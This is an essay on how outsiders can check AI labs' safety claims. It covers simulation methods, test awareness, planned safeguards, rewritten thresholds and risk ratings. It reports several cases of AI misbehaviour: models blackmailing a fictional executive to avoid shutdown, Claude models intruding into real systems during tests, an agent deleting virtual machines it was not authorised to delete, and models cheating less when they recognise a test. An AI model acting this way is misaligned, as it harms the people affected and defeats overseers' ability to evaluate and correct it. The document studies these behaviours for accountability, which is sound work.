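Outsiders can run a rough version of the method. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons. A check like this could expose a claim that was wrong by a factor of ten, but it couldn't verify the figure of 8.6.

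### Simulated tools and simulated users

Coding agents are harder to replay because they read files, run commands and change things as they work. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model imitate the tools. This simulator can use a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only connections to some services. To test its realism, OpenAI showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. This is a good result for the simulator, but it doesn't show that Sol acts the same way with real tools.

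OpenAI could check its simulation more directly by monitoring its employees' actual use of Sol. The simulation had predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitoring showed an increase of similar size. The claim that Sol does this more often inside OpenAI is therefore demonstrated as well as simulated. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others, and unsaved work may have been lost.

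OpenAI uses simulated users in its tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Another AI model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes, so a long conversation can lead to problems that a fixed script would never reach. These simulated users are designed to be adversarial, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Estimating how often real people get a bad answer would require simulated users who behave like real ones, with each type as common as it is among real users.

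### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, contains the best-known invented scenario. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

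Anthropic cautioned that it knew of no such behaviour in real use and that it had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways of reaching their goals. It also acknowledged that putting so many important facts side by side was artificial.

TechCrunch reported in its headline that Anthropic says most AI models "will resort to blackmail". This turned an observation from a fictional office into a forecast about AI models in general. The article itself described the set-up and reported Anthropic's view that such behaviour was unlikely at present. A month earlier, the BBC had led its coverage of a previous version of the test with the blackmail, but included Anthropic's point that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. In both cases, people who saw only the headline missed the caveats.

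The experiments support one claim about the real models, which is that systems several companies had trained to be safe would choose blackmail in at least one situation. A single run is enough to demonstrate this. The 96% figure is the blackmail rate in the staged scenario. Converting it to a rate for real offices would require an estimate of how often an AI agent holds a damaging secret about the person about to shut it down and has no better option. Anthropic did not offer such an estimate.

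It is also unclear how the models interpreted the scenarios. In a follow-up, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it was in a test or in real use. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This suggests that staged scenarios may understate the danger. Later research at Google DeepMind suggests that they may overstate it. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one reasoning trace, it called the scenario "a classic puzzle setup" to which blackmailing Kyle was the solution. The blackmail rate in a staged scenario could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

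### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The label "simulated" was false in the 2026 cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

The term "simulated attacks" would describe the design of the test in these runs. The intrusions are demonstrated, because real models acted on real systems. The runs are weaker evidence for the separate claim that Claude would attack a system it believed to be real, because the models were told that nothing was real. They are still some evidence, because Anthropic found in its own assessment that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it judged the behaviour misaligned.

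OpenAI raises the same difficulty in the GPT-5.6 card, noting that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a passage that cheema quotes, it advises Claude to "behave as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test.

The incidents also exposed a second safety claim, that a staged attack can't reach outsiders. Anyone who runs such an attack makes this claim implicitly, but it is easy to overlook because it concerns the test and not the model. In these runs, the running system lacked the isolation specified in its design. A lab can demonstrate the claim by trying to reach an outside address before the test and recording all network traffic during it. A system card that reports simulated attacks could include the result in one sentence.

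### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, describes how the company tests whether its models behave as intended and where each method falls short. It acknowledges that newer OpenAI models can often tell when they are being tested, and lists this among the limits of the company's fixed tests, which OpenAI combines with monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial audits. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

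A test can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 80% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of the runs it takes for real. The test would show a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use would be 10%. A later version that recognised every test would show a rate of 1% without being any safer. To correct for this, a reader needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

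To measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can tell the model that it is in one, or suppress its internal signs of having noticed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that took the first approach. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment designed to tempt models, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

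Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from its system card, reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above that of the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found this kind of estimate lacking.

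The two approaches don't account for what a model may believe the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially. Correct and false descriptions pushed the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For these tests, a reader who shared the usual suspicion that models behave better when watched would adjust the scores in the wrong direction.

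Replayed conversations look like ordinary use, so models rarely recognize them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests, which were often recognizable from features as simple as exam-style questions. OpenAI likewise reported in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol very rarely reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored during replays, but did so much more in some other tests, particularly impossible coding tasks. These checks can't rule out that a model recognizes a test without writing that down, but the similar results for replayed and real conversations are good evidence for the method.

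Replaying past conversations can't replace invented scenarios, however, because few of those conversations give a model the chance to sabotage a laboratory or blackmail an executive. An AI lab that wants to study such conduct has to stage it, and models recognise staged scenarios most easily. OpenAI advises treating tests in which a model openly reasons about its graders much like tests whose contents leaked into its training data. A claim based on a staged scenario should therefore come with the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognising it, and the result for the remaining runs.

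## Claims about planned safeguards and future conduct

A lab that reports a test or a simulation has at least run one, but a plan gives outsiders nothing to examine except its wording, which is often vague. In October 2024, Anthropic published an overview of 17 security controls that it called planned. It added that many of them were already in place, but didn't say which. Each entry is phrased as an instruction, such as "Implement multi-party authorization", which doesn't show whether the control exists yet. A reader couldn't tell whether an Anthropic employee acting alone could still access the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

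### Four kinds of planned claim

How a claim about the future can fail depends on what the company has said. The examples below are about Larkspur, the fictional office agent.

| Kind | Example | What would show that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "By June, the monitor will catch 95% of unauthorised actions." | A June test finds a lower rate |
| Intention | "We intend to add a monitor in the spring." | Spring ends without a monitor |
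| Conditional commitment | "If Larkspur becomes able to make payments, a person will approve each one." | Larkspur makes a payment that nobody approved |
| Safeguard partly in place | "The monitor covers email now and will cover files by June." | It doesn't cover email today, or files in June |

A forecast can be wrong even if the company does everything it said it would. A company can drop a stated intention without breaking a promise. A conditional commitment is a promise, but no one can check whether the company keeps it until the condition is met, and the company often decides whether that has happened. When a safeguard is only partly in place, the main danger is that readers will think it is complete.

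Outsiders can catch these failures more easily if a claim includes a date, a trigger, an owner and a public sign of completion. The date matters most for forecasts and intentions. Anthropic's first safety policy set a three-month interval for repeating its evaluations, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had improved the quality of the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse was trivial, but Anthropic could identify it only because the policy had set an interval. OpenAI's plan to share more about its monitoring "in the future" sets no date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is late.

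A conditional commitment needs a trigger, preferably one outsiders can see. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment risks once a model reached a certain level of research ability. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that benchmarks could no longer easily rule this level out, so it had relied mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had prepared for this problem by promising a report on sabotage risk for later frontier models that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Outsiders can check this trigger more easily than the old one, because they can compare the two models' published scores. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that the report would follow shortly after launch, and on February 10 it added a dated note linking to the report.

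The owner is the person accountable for the promise. Anthropic named the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive as the people who decided which safeguards Opus 4.6 required.

A sign of completion is useful only if it shows the work is done. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its published safety goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and the other was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can't read the report, and a launch shows only that the work has begun. Anthropic did replace the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

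### How documents separate plans from existing safeguards

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, distinguishes planned safeguards from existing ones. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* quotes the Code's requirement that a developer's framework describe "implemented and planned processes and measures" for assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the quoted wording doesn't require developers to label each measure, so a framework could satisfy it without showing which measures are already in place. METR's example has a key that marks which passages derive from the Code, which from California's safety law SB 53, and which from neither. A similar key could mark every measure as implemented or planned.

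Since February 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have covered the state of its models and safeguards at the time of writing, while a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, covers what the company wants to do next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's contents as public goals on which the company will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's February risk report separates current safeguards from possible future ones. Its summary table has one row for current mitigations and another headed "Looking forward". For novel chemical and biological weapons, the current row lists only ongoing monitoring of the models' capabilities. The "Looking forward" row lists classifier guards, which are automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, as a possibility. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic's "low risk" rating for this threat did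 not count on filters it might add later. However, the forward-looking entries are weak as plans. For example, "We hope to develop new R&D assessment methods" has no date or owner, and no outcome would show that it had failed.

The policy also distinguishes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A demanding security standard from the research organisation RAND appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone, so it would be wrong to quote that standard as Anthropic's promise. The company's own plans include both commitments and forecasts. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic makes a commitment when it says "We will maintain or improve on" existing protections. Its statement "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" is a forecast, and it adds that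 it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### Two studies that scored companies' promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as adversarial testing, security and watermarking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the companies kept them. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers did not find enough evidence.

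The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories develop few models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. The study therefore measures how well companies have shown that they kept their promises, which is also what an outsider needs to know. High scores also need some caution, because one indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and almost any large company could point to something that fits.

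A company that keeps a promise might have done the same work without making it. Partly to clear this up, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it. Such a report would provide a date and a public sign of completion.

The July 2023 version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, a condition that was easy to overlook. A company well behind the leaders could have released one model after another without the commitments applying. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own best model.

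In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the safety organisation SaferAI, examined what companies promise. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them.

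| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The scores are for documents, so they don't show how the companies behave. They also depend on the researchers' idea of good practice, and other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. The criteria come from a scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Each part of the 51% comes from something at least one AI company had already put in writing, so that figure is harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%.

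Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is still unclear, and a promise only to consider pausing would be hard to violate.

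A good score in one study is weak evidence of a good score in the other. A company could score well in Wang and colleagues' study by making promises that are easy to keep, and well in Stelling and colleagues' study by making demanding promises that it then ignores.

### When the wording of a promise changes

Checking a promise also requires knowing exactly what the company promised. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a change log or giving a reason. Anthropic does publish change logs, and they show that changing a word or two can significantly alter a commitment.

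The promise about sabotage reports is a small example. In the first version of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic said it had promised these reports for "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining in the changelog that the new text matched the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The extra word narrows the promise, because a small, cheap model that outperformed Opus 4.5 might not count as a frontier model. But the change corrected a misquoted promise, and Anthropic recorded the date, both wordings and the reason. Unfortunately, Anthropic's policy page gave a third version on the same day, covering frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5, which would exempt a model that was only slightly better.

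Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons mattered more. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model meets the new threshold only if a well-funded team could use it for work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. The lower threshold, for known weapons, still uses "significantly help".

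Anthropic called the new wording a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, but wrote in its policy log that the new version "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The case for calling it a clarification is that the feared outcome has not changed. If a shortage of top experts is the main barrier to novel weapons, as Anthropic believes, then naming that barrier in the threshold describes the company's original concern more precisely.

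The new threshold is harder to reach, which supports calling the change a "revision". A model that saved a skilled team months of work but couldn't replace a leading specialist would give significant help without substituting for anyone, so it could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic's premise is also open to dispute, since a well-funded programme might succeed with good but not outstanding scientists, and a model could help them past many smaller obstacles. "Revision" is the better word because a clarification should leave every model on the same side of the threshold as before, at least on the meaning the company intended, and this change doesn't.

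A change in a threshold's wording affects how readers compare documents over time. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give extra help ("uplift") to well-resourced groups developing novel weapons. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing rare experts. Both models are below "the threshold", but the second judgment is compatible with a good deal of help that the first ruled out. A lab that rewrites a threshold could prevent this confusion by judging its next model against both versions. A threshold set in advance works somewhat like a preregistered hypothesis, and it is less useful as a check if the company can change it without readers noticing.

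An earlier change, to the threshold for automated AI research, is more plausibly a clarification. The February 2026 policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic said it had meant the first. The current policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

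Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance, which is fair if it had always meant the pace of progress. But it also notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress, so the reading it kept is probably harder to meet. Anyone who had relied on the other reading lost a threshold that would have applied sooner. The contents list of Anthropic's August risk report labels both this change and the biological one "Updated threshold", without showing that they differ.

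The policy changed most in how binding it is. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, moved the most demanding requirements into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

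Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was more binding. A commenter on the post objected that Anthropic employees had actively given that impression by saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revisions, but this doesn't answer the commenter's complaint about what staff told people. A company that reserves the right to change a commitment should say so whenever it cites that commitment as a reason for trust.

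### A threshold met on expected progress

In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic labelled one claim about the future unusually well. The claim concerned the same threshold for automated research. Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

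On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the basis for this decision as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not "what we have observed from current models". Companies have a legal reason to label forecasts in such filings, because US law protects some forward-looking statements. Whatever the motive, readers can learn what they need from the sentence, namely that Anthropic's staff made a judgment, that it rests partly on a forecast, and that they shouldn't expect a test of a current model to confirm it.

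The label also explains an apparent contradiction. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns progress Anthropic expects to make.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures, close to the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and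 Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

That estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic had met the threshold on observed progress alone. The threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares the current pace with progress made without significant help from AI, but the previous year's progress may have had such help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still thought the evidence was strong enough to object to Anthropic's decision in the Mythos 5.2 card.

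Anthropic has a good reason to take expectations into account. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had occurred before. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is over. A company that waited for benchmark results would put its safeguards in place too late.

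But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. If progress doesn't speed up in 2027, Anthropic could still say that the acceleration was coming. Even a rough range and a year would let readers find out whether the forecast was right.

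The announcement also means that Anthropic has reached the threshold for a conditional commitment. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to complete its ambitious security research projects and to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The policy sets no deadlines for these measures but requires public risk reports on their status, reviewed by at least one outside party. The jailbreak goal is the easiest to check, because Anthropic could have its own testers and the bounty hunters test the same safeguards for the same period and publish how many jailbreaks each group found. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and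 that further reports would follow.

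## Risk ratings, expert judgment and outside review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks. It called the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it chose "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The table that lists these ratings gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. (Anthropic has since raised the February rating for known weapons to "low".)

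Each rating is a judgment, so no single test can confirm or refute it. But Anthropic published much of the reasoning behind its ratings, so outsiders can check whether the evidence supports each step.

### How Anthropic reached "very low"

The argument about automated research is the shortest of the four. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could gain control of powerful new technology. Its case that this risk was very low had three steps:

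1. Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for other fields, such as energy and weapons development.
3. As long as models fall short of full automation, the risk of this kind of catastrophe is low.

Anthropic listed five pieces of evidence for the first step.

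| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public software benchmark | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First in-house suite of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second in-house suite of research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None believed it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
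| Tracking of how fast models improve | Progress "relatively steady", with low confidence |

The two in-house suites gave the rating little support. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on the first, so that suite couldn't measure how much more the model could do. It narrowly passed the threshold on the second, but that threshold was the opinion of the person who designed the suite. That left the survey as the main support for the rating. Staff said the model had "raw power" but could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

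Anthropic used risk ratings inconsistently even within this section. It wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", but two pages later it concluded that the risk was "very low", without explaining the difference.

### METR's review of the February rating

In May 2026, METR published a review of this section and concluded that it "does not adequately support its conclusion". METR nevertheless agreed with the "very low" rating. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and after months of public use nobody had reported the model automating an important field. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. The rating was therefore probably right when Anthropic published it, but readers of the report did not yet have good grounds to believe it.

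Most of the objections in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerned the survey. The lowest answer available on the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have ticked that box whether they each put the chance at 40% or at one in a million. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting staff enter any percentage.

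The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff read in the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

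Even a neutral survey would have had limits. METR considered 16 responses a small sample, and it doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%.

METR also found gaps in the argument itself. Anthropic had ruled out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research without it. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but noted that Anthropic had asserted this without argument. METR graded five of the section's main claims and found significant issues with the reasoning behind three. It was uncertain about the claim that a lack of full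 automation is enough to make the risk low.

### Rating systems that define their words

Medicine has a standard system for grading evidence, called GRADE, that could have exposed these weaknesses before publication. Panels that write treatment guidelines use it to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect, on four levels from "high" to "very low". "High" means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel can then lower the rating for any of five reasons or raise it for a few others, such as a very large effect.

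GRADE was not designed for AI risk, but its five reasons for lowering certainty fit the February case well.

| GRADE's reason | What it means | The February evidence on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the method could push results one way | Leading survey wording, and follow-ups only with staff who gave worrying answers |
| Inconsistency | Results differ without a good explanation | Productivity estimates from 30% to 700% |
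| Indirectness | The evidence answers a different question | AI research stands in for all fields, and full automation for acceleration |
| Imprecision | Too little data to narrow down the answer | 16 responses, with a lowest option of "under 50%" |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome results may be missing | Outsiders can't see what else Anthropic measured |

On the last point, METR had seen some of the non-public material and found Anthropic's summaries generally consistent with it.

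The phrase "very low" could easily mislead someone who knows both systems, because it describes the evidence in GRADE and the danger in a risk report. A lab could truthfully report a very low risk with very low certainty, and a reader deciding whether to rely on the rating would need to know both.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rates confidence and likelihood separately. Under its guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between findings as low, medium or high. Together these ratings give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors use these terms only when they know enough to estimate a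 probability.

Anthropic came closest to this with novel weapons, where it gave both a level of risk and a level of uncertainty. It couldn't adopt the IPCC's likelihood scale unchanged, because the lowest step covers anything up to 1%, and few people would call a 1% chance of a disaster far worse than COVID-19 "very low". A lab would need steps below 1%, perhaps one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, and would have to say what period these probabilities covered.

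The main objection to putting numbers on risks is that nobody knows the numbers. Anthropic wrote in February that its staff had no consensus on how likely the harms from automated research were. A single figure would hide that disagreement, but a range covering most of the staff's estimates would show it. Even a range as wide as "between one in a hundred thousand and one in a hundred" would be more informative than "very low", because readers would see that some staff considered the harms a thousand times more likely than others did.

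Undefined words cause more trouble when a lab combines several of them. In August, Anthropic's argument about misaligned models had eight numbered claims. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the structure behind them, in which Anthropic splits the risk into different types of misalignment and breaks each one into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

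Anthropic called hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly "very unlikely" and said safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. This wording is consistent with risks that differ by a factor of 100. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, then 40% of the harm remains. The risk is then 4% of the expected harm if "very unlikely" means 10%, and 0.04% if it means 0.1%.

Mowshowitz noticed another problem with the sum. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall, though it settled on "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. But in one of the eight claims, it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as sabotage of the training data, as "low" rather than "very low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that it limited the analysis to misalignment that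 arises by accident, but a reader who saw only the headline rating would not know that. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium", and said that without strict definitions the conclusion would be "kind of vibey".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report also shows what can happen to a judgment between the private and public versions of a document. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research included a doubling in the pace of progress.

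METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

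The two versions are consistent. If the estimate was more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was below one half. The public sentence gave the more likely answer but left out the chance that it was wrong. If Anthropic had put that chance at, say, 40%, "probably not yet" would have been accurate and only one word longer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though those models might already have crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic describes a doubling as a possible early warning of much faster acceleration, not as evidence that the danger has arrived.

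The same day, METR released a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, METR had access to internal data for 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with researchers. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of the team supported the estimate that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

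Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two.

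METR also gave what it called a subjective estimate that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up less than this, because a programmer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

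METR's "about twice as fast" is a judged claim, as Anthropic's "not yet" was. METR's is better labelled because METR said what kind of task it covered, that the team was not unanimous, and which other values it would have found believable. In its summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that METR's claim covered well-specified tasks.

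Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, arguing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

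### What reviewers may publish

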